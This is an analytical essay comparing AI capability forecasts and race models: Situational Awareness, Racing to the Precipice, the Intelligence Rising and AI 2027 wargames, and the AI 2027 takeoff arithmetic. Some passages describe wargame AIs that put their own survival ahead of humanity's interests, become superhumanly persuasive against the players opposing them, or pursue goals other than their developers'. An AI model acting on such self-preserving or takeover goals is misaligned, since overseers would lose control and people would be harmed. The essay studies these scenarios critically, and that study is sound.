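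He doesn't expect the United States to keep such a lead through computing power. China has built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he estimates that its AI chips are only two to three times worse for the money. The American advantage is in algorithms, and he thinks it could soon be equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. At his trend of tenfold growth a year, that would be a lead of one to two years.

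A spy could wipe out this lead. Aschenbrenner claims that someone could explain the main algorithmic recipes in a one-hour call. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be even worse, because the thief would get the automated researcher itself. In *Lock Down the Labs* he complains that AI companies can barely keep out amateur hackers. RAND also considers algorithmic insights hard to protect, since they exist in documents, conversations and people's heads as well as in code. It warns that stealing them could save a rival years.

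This is his main reason for predicting, in *The Project*, that the American government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. He doubts that a private company could resist Chinese intelligence, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command such a powerful weapon. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay, describes the plan as nationalisation. Aschenbrenner leaves the form of government control open, but thinks AI companies are more likely to work with the Pentagon as Boeing does.

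The idea spread quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing it into the mainstream. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a two-year lead, so that it has time to stop for six months if a system looks unsafe. With a two-month lead, he expects the country to rush. The lead in 2026 was closer to two months than to two years. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about seven months.

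The same article argues that a lead this short has no military value because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. This is a good objection to measuring the lead in months of model progress, but it applies less to cyberattacks, which Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could carry out before any army had adopted it.

### Does the method work?

The comparison with schoolchildren is flawed, as Aschenbrenner admits. In August 2024 a critique in Lawfare called it a "leap of faith" to treat GPT-4 as a bright high schooler, a claim that the forecast for 2027 builds on. GPT-4 beat most high schoolers on exams, but a high schooler can start a job and be better at it a month later. That improvement requires long-term memory, which even GPT-5 lacked. The extrapolation also assumes that equal increases in effective compute produce equal steps in ability. School ages can't test this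 assumption because they only rank the levels.

The computation used to train a model does not alone determine its ability. METR scores cited in Situational Awareness rose from 5% to nearly 40% with the same base model. Training data matters too, and Situational Awareness acknowledges that progress could stall if developers ran out of good text before finding a substitute.

His forecasts of spending and construction have done well. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* predicted that the largest training cluster would use about one gigawatt in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's ranking of data centres by power capacity listed Colossus 2, the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. He also predicted about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year,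 though not all of it is for AI.

His chip forecast may be too high. He expected deliveries in 2026 equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's entire stock in May at around 20 million, so the year's deliveries would have to at least equal that stock.

He also expected AI to beat people with doctorates at "raw problem-solving" by 2025 or 2026. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score supports this, at least in mathematics. Unhobbling also went much as he predicted. The first reasoning model appeared three months after the essay, and agents became widely available the following year.

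These successes are better evidence for his trends than for his levels. A one-gigawatt data centre confirms that computing power grew as expected, but it doesn't show how much computing power an AI researcher requires. His forecast for an AI researcher runs to the end of 2027, and OpenAI's "automated research intern", which handles tasks of a few days, falls well short of the weeks of independent work he described. Private companies were also still developing the leading models, although his forecast of a government project runs until 2028.

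Failing to reach the level in 2027 would not refute the method, because the level might need more effective compute. Aschenbrenner argues that we should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude AGI needs, not how many years. Suppose AGI could need anywhere from zero to ten more orders of magnitude, with every amount equally likely. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for five years, there is a 50% chance of AGI in that time. If growth then slows to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the other 50% is spread over the next 20 years.

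He expects such a slowdown after the early 2030s, when spending reaches the limit of what the economy can support. Epoch AI similarly finds that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI computing power over the next few years, but that further growth would then require an economic transformation.

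## Levels as moves in a strategy game: Intelligence Rising

Davidson and Aschenbrenner mostly extrapolate trends, but competitors in a race also react to each other. A company that sees a rival catching up might skip safety tests, and a government that expects to lose might try to steal or destroy the leader's system. Researchers have studied these reactions with mathematical models and role-play games.

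### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the simplest formal version of the race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, because nobody else finishes.

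A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If both took every precaution, A would win by 0.3. But B could overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, so A has to cut its safety too, and B can respond again. This stops when A's safety is down to 0.3. A's score is then 0.6, which B can't beat even with no precautions. A still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

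Now suppose enmity is only 0.5. To overtake A, B needs a safety level just below A's minus 0.3, and that is also B's expected payoff from winning. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is half of A's safety level. The two are equal when A's safety is 0.6, so A can stop cutting there, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The general rule is

leader's safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1.

The danger therefore depends on the size of the lead, which a ladder that only ranks the teams doesn't show. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.03 gives 97%. A lead of 0.3 means that the rival would have to give up 30 percentage points of safety to close the gap, and nobody has measured a real lead in this way.

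### More information can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance sets each team's capability, with every value from 0 to some maximum equally likely. A high maximum means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
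|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting safety will change the result. With two teams, it has a 50% chance of winning anyway, and if it would have won, cutting safety only adds risk. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety. Ignorance is always the safest case in the model. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

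This result is awkward for anyone who publishes a capability ladder, because placing every company on it gives rivals this information. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing even about their own capability, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Benchmarks and time horizons have since given companies a much better idea. I don't think the result is a good argument for secrecy, though. The model leaves out treaties, which depend on each side being able to check what the other is doing, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

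A model that reduces capability to a single number leaves out much of what matters in a race. Teams in it can't catch up through research, steal from each other, earn money from a system that is halfway to the goal, or use an early system as a weapon. A team that falls behind can respond only by taking fewer precautions.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game that began as an unnamed project of Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about how AI might develop. There are five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play game, a tabletop one and an educational board game.

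The game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Some play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and others play AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. The game's story covers about a decade.

One short version of the game has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each. In each round, a team takes two actions, one of which must be public, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. A facilitator then rolls several six-sided dice to settle each action, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. An action that needs only one success has a one-in-three chance with one die and about a 70% chance with three.

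Successful research opens a new technology level, which then gives the team other things to develop. A level called "Language 1" includes:

- A general language model, which the team publishes as a paper and which adds one point of talent.
- Prompt continuation, a product that adds one point to the budget.
- Automated propaganda, a capability that adds one point of soft power, or political influence.

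A level in this game is a move as well as a measure of progress. Talent and money help a team reach the next level, so a small early lead can grow. The levels form a branching tree rather than a single ladder, so one team can be ahead in language while another is ahead in another area.

The top level is "radically transformative AI", which roughly means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A team that deploys it can settle the race. A game can also end before any team reaches that level if the teams agree to stop, go to war or run out of rounds.

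### What happened in the games

In a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They describe several recurring patterns:

- A race usually develops between the technology companies. Companies stress safety when they talk to governments, but often give it a low priority internally.
- Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Axios reports that the developers had become more concerned about this over time.
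- Cybersecurity is critical, since a team can lose its lead to a thief.
- Teams often reach international agreements, but these don't always hold.
- Unexpected crises can change the course of a game, and AI causes serious trouble, such as misinformation, long before it becomes radically transformative.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead is always safer, because the leader can take more precautions. In Intelligence Rising, a bigger lead may also provoke a military attack, by convincing a rival government that it can't catch up and has to act before it is too late. If real governments would behave like this, a moderate lead could be safer than a very large one.

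There are good reasons not to treat these patterns as forecasts. The evidence comes from facilitators' experience, and people remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one that ended in compromise. Many of the facilitators' conclusions also concern a game they helped design. And the players were not a random sample of officials and executives. People who volunteer to spend hours on a simulated AI race probably already find the idea plausible, and may play accordingly.

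The rules also encourage racing, since they give teams rival interests and a technology tree with an enormous prize at the top. The 43 games shared most of this structure, so they provide much less evidence than 43 independent cases would. The companies' double talk about safety is somewhat better evidence because it came from the players' own choices, though they may have been acting out what they already believed about technology companies.

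An experiment could help separate the effects of the rules from those of the players. Facilitators could randomly assign groups to games with rivals' technology levels either hidden or visible, half to each version, and record how much each team spends on safety. This would directly test the claim that information makes races more dangerous, although the results would show only how people behave in an afternoon game with nothing real at stake.

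### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, runs its own four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run it more than 30 times, and players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

The exercise skips the lower levels and starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. The organisers chose this point because they consider it the last in their story that is close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, but will consider extreme measures afterwards.

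The theft puts the two sides on the same level at the start, but China then advances more slowly. In *AI 2027*, China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, so it can run fewer copies of the stolen AI and fewer experiments. Before the theft, China's best company is about six months behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's other competitors are three to nine months behind.

In Intelligence Rising, teams have to invest in research to reach a new level. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game in which AI improves on a schedule instead. Steven Adler played the AI in a game of about a dozen people, whose roles included the US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

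In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. If each round covers three months, players who start in April get about three rounds, or an hour and a half, before then. By January, AI has already tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, so each round would contain at least nine months of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

Dice determine the AI's goals. Adler, playing the AI, rolled a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The game therefore treats an AI's loyalty separately from its level, which neither the DeepMind scale nor OpenAI's stages do. A country could reach the highest level first and still lose because its AI pursued different goals.

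Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. Sometimes governments do so little that the leading company ends up in charge.

### How the games shaped AI 2027

*AI 2027* lists wargames among its sources, along with trend extrapolation and expert feedback. Its main page cites about 25 wargames, while AI Futures Project's own account cites "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people. Neither source identifies which events in the story came from a game.

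The games were probably most useful for the political half of the plot. Forecasters can use trends in computing power to estimate when a company might build a superhuman coder, but not to predict how a president would react to hearing that China had stolen it. A dozen people arguing in character might bring up reactions that a lone writer would miss, though it is much less clear whether they would bring up the likeliest ones.

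Games informed the *AI 2027* scenario, and the exercise now takes its starting point and pace from that scenario. That most runs end in superintelligence is therefore almost no evidence about whether the scenario's pace is right. The players' choices about theft, war and treaties are more informative, but only on the assumption that AI improves that quickly.

Other groups have changed the story while keeping the format. Sentient Futures, which works on animal welfare, ran the original exercise once, then wrote a new scenario with roles for meat producers, alternative-protein companies, advocates and funders. Its version had four rounds in three hours. The group described its starting forecast as amateur, but it didn't need a precise one to get animal advocates thinking about what they would do.

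### What a game needs from a ladder

A game with four to six rounds has room for only a handful of levels. If there were 20, nobody would get near the top before the game ended. But having so few levels makes progress look more sudden than it is. A system that would in reality improve a little every week stays the same for half an hour in the game, then suddenly becomes much more capable. Players who respond to such jumps may conclude that governments will get no warning, even though part of the surprise comes from the length of the rounds.

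One solution is to stay at a single level. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and must recommend a response to one crisis at a particular point in AI's development. This gives them longer to think about that level, but they can't see how their decision would affect the next one.

A game also needs clear triggers so that everyone agrees when a team has reached a new level. Facilitators can announce it. Real companies and governments would have to decide from mixed evidence, as the argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI showed, and might disagree for months about whether anything important had happened. Removing this disagreement from the game makes it easier to write a treaty that bans going beyond a certain level and to see when somebody has broken it.

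Even a carefully defined level may not settle what an AI can do. In a small game that Kwa (2026) ran at METR, one manager and two researchers played themselves. Their AIs had a 50% time horizon of about 200 hours and an 80% horizon of 40 hours on tasks with easily checked results. For work that was harder to check, the gamemaster had to decide how well the AIs did. Much of the work in a government or a company is hard to check, so a game that simulates it can depend heavily on the gamemaster's guesses.

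Players also need to see who is ahead, or they have little to react to. In the formal model, this information tends to make a race more dangerous. Real competitors know less, especially about a rival's unreleased systems, so a game that shows every team's level might exaggerate the pressure to cut corners. It might also miss the danger that a government attacks because it wrongly believes its rival is about to win.

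The highest capability levels are the hardest to play. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. A facilitator can declare that an AI is now better than any human at strategy, but a human still has to think of its next move. Games are therefore least reliable at the levels where one side might gain a decisive advantage. The result may also depend on when the facilitator decides that the AI has become superhumanly persuasive, since it could then talk every other player out of opposing it.

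## AI 2027: from the superhuman coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts with a superhuman coder, the first of four milestones in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that this AI arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. The median estimate is about a year, with a very wide range.

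### The four milestones

- Superhuman coder (SC): As described earlier, 5% of the company's computing budget runs 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): The same numbers and speed, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): As fast and numerous as an SAR, but vastly better at research than the best human. The gap between an SAR and an SIAR is twice the gap between an AI that matches the company's median researcher and an SAR.
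- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its lead over the best professional in a field is twice the best professional's lead over the median one.

"Coding tasks" include building and running experiments. Choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them is a separate skill, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call "research taste". A superhuman coder (SC) will have some research taste, but the definition of an SC doesn't require any. An SC can't arrive after a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because coding is part of research, but one system could reach both milestones at once.

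Speed in these definitions means how quickly an AI finishes a task, excluding time spent waiting for experiments, not how fast it thinks or types. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a leading company to spend on automated research by then. They measure the "30 times as many agents" against the staff they projected in 2025 for a company without automation, so a company can't get closer to the milestone by firing its engineers.

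"Twice" in the last two definitions means multiplying by a ratio twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company whose researchers all had the best taste would make 3.25 times as much progress as one whose researchers all had median taste. Two gaps of that size multiply to 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10.6, so an SIAR is roughly ten times as good at research as an SAR.

### Turning a century of research into a year

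For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people would need to make the next AI without AI help or more computing power for training. They then divide this time by the progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
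| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take people four years. At a constant multiplier of 5 it would take 9.6 months, and at 25 it would take less than two. In the forecast, the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each unit of progress, averaging about 6, 9, 14 and 20 over the four successive years' worth of human work. Those years of work then take about 2.0, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, or 4.8 months in total. The 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR lowers the median to about four months, which puts the arrival of the SAR in July 2027.

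The same calculation for any step is

time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where H is the human-only time, and a and b are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. For the next two steps this gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, the same as the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Adding up the medians would put superintelligence around the end of 2027. The simulation's median is later, April 2028, because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, and the chance that at least one does is larger.

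Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for estimates. Four of them estimated that the step from SC to SAR would take 0.55 years, and three estimated that the next step would take one year. These estimates are about two and three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's own, but they still imply much faster progress than AI has ever made.

The match between the forecast and the story is not independent evidence for either. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones but was mainly an explanation of reasoning the team already had. Making takeoff twice as fast or half as fast would have meant rewriting much of the plot, so the team made few changes.

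The dates also depend on the SC arriving in March 2027. *AI 2027* notes that a later SC would imply a slower takeoff, because it would suggest that the later steps are harder too. A successor model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original did.

### Estimating the human-only times

The four years between SC and SAR come from a list of things the first SC might lack:

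- Nothing (15%). People are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard, so the first SC may turn out to be an excellent researcher as well. This takes no time.
- Practice at research, which new training environments could provide at no greater cost in computation (25%). This takes about two years.
- Practice that needs much more computation, such as running large research projects in teams (30%). This takes about five years.
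- An ability that requires a scientific breakthrough, such as learning from far less data (30%). This also takes about five years.

For the step from SAR to SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume diminishing returns. They suppose that it takes 10 years of human research in total to build an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and 5 more to get from there to an SAR. Total research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The gap to an SIAR is twice as big, so total research has to grow by that factor twice:

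15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34

That is 19 more years. But if the 5 years were really 10, total research would double from 10 to 20 years, and the next gap would take two more doublings, from 20 to 80. The SIAR would then need 60 more years instead of 19. Small differences in an early guess therefore become much larger later.

The last step is about one and a half times as big as the one before, partly because an ASI has to surpass people in every field. The 80% range for this step, from 2.4 years to a million years, allows for the possibility that better software alone can't produce an ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high.

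### Estimating the multipliers

An SC would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how much cheap, fast coding could help with the rest:

- The company could give its most important project all of its chips for a while, because the chips would no longer sit idle while people write code (1.5 to 3 times faster).
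- Teams could redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2 times).
- Agents could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, which would slow research down (0.8 to 1 times).

Together these give a factor of 5.8, which they lower to 5.

An extended version of the same method gives 417 for an SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this number because it "feels too high". That is also a reason to doubt the 5 for the SC, and they acknowledge that it points to a lower value.

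For the SAR they rely on surveys instead. They imagine replacing every researcher with a digital copy that works 30 times faster. The chips don't get any faster, so each copy has only a thirtieth of the computing power for every hour of its own time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would leave them at 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who need more computation, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Research is then 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times faster. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and so nearly 8, but this hardly matters given how rough the other inputs are.)

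Next, the forecasters multiply by 3 because there are also 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the best researcher, and by roughly a half because the copies all think alike. The result is 26. A second survey, of five current and former employees of AI companies, gives 24 after some adjustments. Both results include the same factor of 2.5, so they don't independently confirm each other. That factor comes from eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

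Survey respondents have no experience to draw on for stages beyond the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the SAR's multiplier of 25 by 10 to get 250 for an SIAR, because its research taste is about ten times better, and then by 8 to get 2,000 for an ASI. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to settle the question by extrapolation.

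### Agent-0 to Agent-5

In the story, OpenBrain goes through these milestones with a series of numbered models:

| Model | Date in the story | What it can do | Milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Late 2025 | OpenBrain's best public model, with 10^27 operations of training | Below SC | – |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at long tasks | Below SC | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 |
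| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost matches top experts at research engineering, with research taste at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists | Below SC | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes as well as the best engineers, but faster and in 200,000 copies | SC | 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human, in 300,000 copies | SAR | 50 |
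| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far exceeds the best human researcher, in 400,000 copies | SIAR in November, ASI in December | 250, then 2,000 (from the forecast) |

The AI 2027 chapter "Stumbling Agents", set in mid-2025, describes AI assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses but often make mistakes. Coding agents take instructions through workplace chat and sometimes save their users days of work. Despite its title, the chapter "Coding Automation", set in early 2026, describes an AI well below the superhuman coder. This AI, Agent-1, is like "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", so people have to cut its work into small pieces. Even with Agent-2, every researcher manages a team of AIs.

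*AI 2027* sets no formal conditions for these earlier levels, but it does predict some test scores for Agent-1. It expects Agent-1 to score 80% on OSWorld, a set of basic computer tasks, which would match a skilled non-expert. It also expects Agent-1 to match top experts given eight hours on the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench.

Agent-3 is the SC in *AI 2027*. According to AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, OpenBrain can use 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed. Several copies often work together as one agent, so *AI 2027* counts the workforce as 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. At 30 agents per person, that corresponds to a company with about 1,700 researchers. The story gives Agent-3 a multiplier of 4 instead of the forecast's 5, perhaps because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their estimates after fixing the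 story's timeline.

Agent-3 advances beyond the superhuman coder level as OpenBrain has it write new training environments for its own weak skills, including research taste. By June, Agent-3 has raised the multiplier to 10, though research would still slow by 50% without people. The multiplier reaches 25 in August, when the story's timeline places the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), although Agent-4 isn't named until the September chapter.

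### Amdahl's law and the unautomated remainder

Newman (2025) argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that these multipliers are too large, though he considers the scenario the best-researched case for such an early date. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is superhuman at 190 of them but is no real help with the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, then by Amdahl's law research can become at most 100 times faster. That limit would rule out the multipliers for the SIAR and the ASI.

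One reply is that an AI that is no better than a person at an activity can still do it much faster. An SAR works 30 times faster by definition. If it does the last ten activities as well as a person but at that speed, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. The objection is stronger for activities that take a fixed time, such as running an experiment on a given number of chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that even a fixed time per experiment doesn't limit progress, because AI can choose better experiments. If half of a researcher's time goes into carrying out experiments and AI can't speed up that half, then under Amdahl's law AI can at most double how quickly the researcher gets through a given list of tasks. But the law doesn't limit how useful those tasks are, so if AI also picks experiments that are each five times as useful, progress can be up to ten times faster.

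This is a good answer to the simple version of the objection, but it also means that the later milestones depend on how far research taste can improve beyond the best human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the best possible taste is worth at least 1,000 times as much as the best human's. They argue that the value of taste keeps rising steeply among top researchers, so people are unlikely to be near the limit. That supports some room for improvement, but not a 1,000-fold improvement. They compare themselves to a caveman who walks into the sea until it gets too deep, then wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

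Under the formula for the length of each step, going from SC to ASI would take about 5 years instead of one if the multiplier got stuck at 25, the level of an SAR, and about 12 years if it got stuck at 10. Most of that time would come from the last step, which involves 95 years of human work. A sceptic could therefore accept the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder and still reject a one-year takeoff. *AI 2027* has the multiplier rise to 1,000,000 by 2035, but growth beyond 1,000 matters much less, since Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story would be about the same if it levelled off there.

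In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's authors replied that they had already accounted for these bottlenecks in their analysis, but stressed that they were very uncertain. In his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman concedes that he had misread some of the model, especially the meaning of "superhuman AI researcher". He still finds the very high speedups hard to accept, but acknowledges that his intuition may be wrong.

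### Limited computing power for experiments

AI developers learn a lot by running experiments, and adding researchers doesn't add chips to run them on. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this, so the disagreement is about how severe the shortage of computing power is. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) provides 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed, or 900 times as much labour, yet they expect research to go only 25 times faster. In the story, Agent-4's 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers, but they speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times because they are short of computing power for experiments.

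How quickly AI gets from superhuman coder to superintelligence depends largely on a number called r. Each time total research effort doubles, the AI's value as a researcher doubles r times. If r is above 1, AIs that do their own research improve faster and faster, and if it is below 1, their improvement slows. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r is about 4. Davidson lowered his best guess from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by 2025. Making an AI researcher ten times as valuable would take about 1.8 times as much total research effort if r is 4, but almost 7 times as much if r is 1.2.

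As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise it, Erdil and Barnett argue that r is probably near or below 1 once we account for the need for data and experiments. Even if it starts higher, they expect it to fall below 1 soon after a software-driven takeoff begins. Software efficiency would then grow less than tenfold before the feedback loop ran out, which is probably far too little to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

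Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the usual way of measuring r misses the most important gains. Researchers typically ask how much less computation a new algorithm needs to match an old model. They could also ask how much more computation an old algorithm would need to match a new model, and it might be that no amount would be enough. Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his r to allow for gains in what AI can do with the same computing power, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is not enough. This is a reasonable argument for a higher r, but it doesn't establish a value of 4, because such gains are harder to measure, as they admit.

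AI 2027 also gives evidence that researchers matter even when computing power is fixed. The median estimate from the eight people surveyed was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at their company were as good as the best researcher there instead of the median researcher. AI companies also pay their top researchers enormous salaries, and models keep getting better with the same amount of computing power. The improvement in models is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it comes from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one that took more computing power to train. High salaries suggest that a few people with excellent taste are worth a lot when chips are scarce, but they don't show that hundreds of thousands of such researchers would be worth much more than a few hundred, since all of them would be competing for the same chips.

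Another version of the objection is that algorithms will be close to their physical limits by the time AI can do all of AI research. In the story, they are still far from those limits. According to the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same skills. That figure is an assumption of the story, but today's models also need far more data than people do, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement.

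Erdil and Barnett also question the order of the milestones. They think AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate most other work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the abilities are broad, but expect research to come first because companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, have plenty of data about it, and don't need robots to do it. They point out that coding has already been one of the easiest jobs to automate. That is good evidence for an early superhuman coder, but weaker evidence for an early superhuman AI researcher, because checking whether code works is much easier than checking whether a research idea is good.

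### What counts as coding or research?

Lifland co-wrote both the forecast for the SC's arrival and the takeoff forecast, but the two define the SC slightly differently. The company runs 30 agents for every research engineer in the arrival forecast, and 30 for every researcher in the takeoff forecast. At a company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them engineers, that is 12,000 agents under the first definition and 30,000 under the second. The forecasts also differ on research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, while the takeoff forecast's calculations put it at the 25th percentile. This affects how long the next step, from SC to SAR, takes, because the difference between them is mostly taste.

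The name "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) causes bigger problems. It suggests a system that does the work of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, such as designing algorithms and analysing experiments. But building a better model also involves collecting data, keeping huge clusters of chips running, testing for dangerous behaviour and judging whether the model is good at things like creative writing. *AI 2027* defines the SAR as covering "all cognitive AI research tasks", which leaves open how many of these other tasks count.

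An SAR may not need to be an expert in all of them. Human researchers have improved models' creative writing without being great novelists, and an AI that learns new skills as efficiently as a person could learn what it needs as it works. But such an AI would nearly match people at most cognitive tasks, which is a much higher standard than the name suggests.

How the SAR is defined affects both the years of human work and the multiplier in the takeoff calculation. If the SAR is a narrow specialist, building it might take only four years of human work beyond the SC, but the tasks it can't do would hold research back, so a multiplier of 25 looks too high. If it can do everything that goes into building a better model, 25 is more plausible, but four years may not be enough to build it.

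## How capability levels drive the race in AI 2027, and what makes a system decisive

The milestones in the takeoff forecast describe what OpenBrain's AIs can do, but the plot of *AI 2027* depends just as much on how governments react. Most of the big decisions come soon after a new AI arrives, and they get more drastic as the AIs get more capable.

| Date | Newest AI (progress multiplier) | Decision that follows | China's position |
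|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 (1.5) | China nationalises AI research | 12% of the world's AI computing power, six months behind |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 (3) | China steals the weights | About half of OpenBrain's computing power |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 (25) | The White House asks for a plan to strike Chinese data centres | 10% of computing power against OpenBrain's 20%, two months behind |
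| October 2027 | Agent-4 (50 in September) | A committee votes on whether to keep using it | Two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 (250, from the forecast) | The President turns down a pause | Three months behind |
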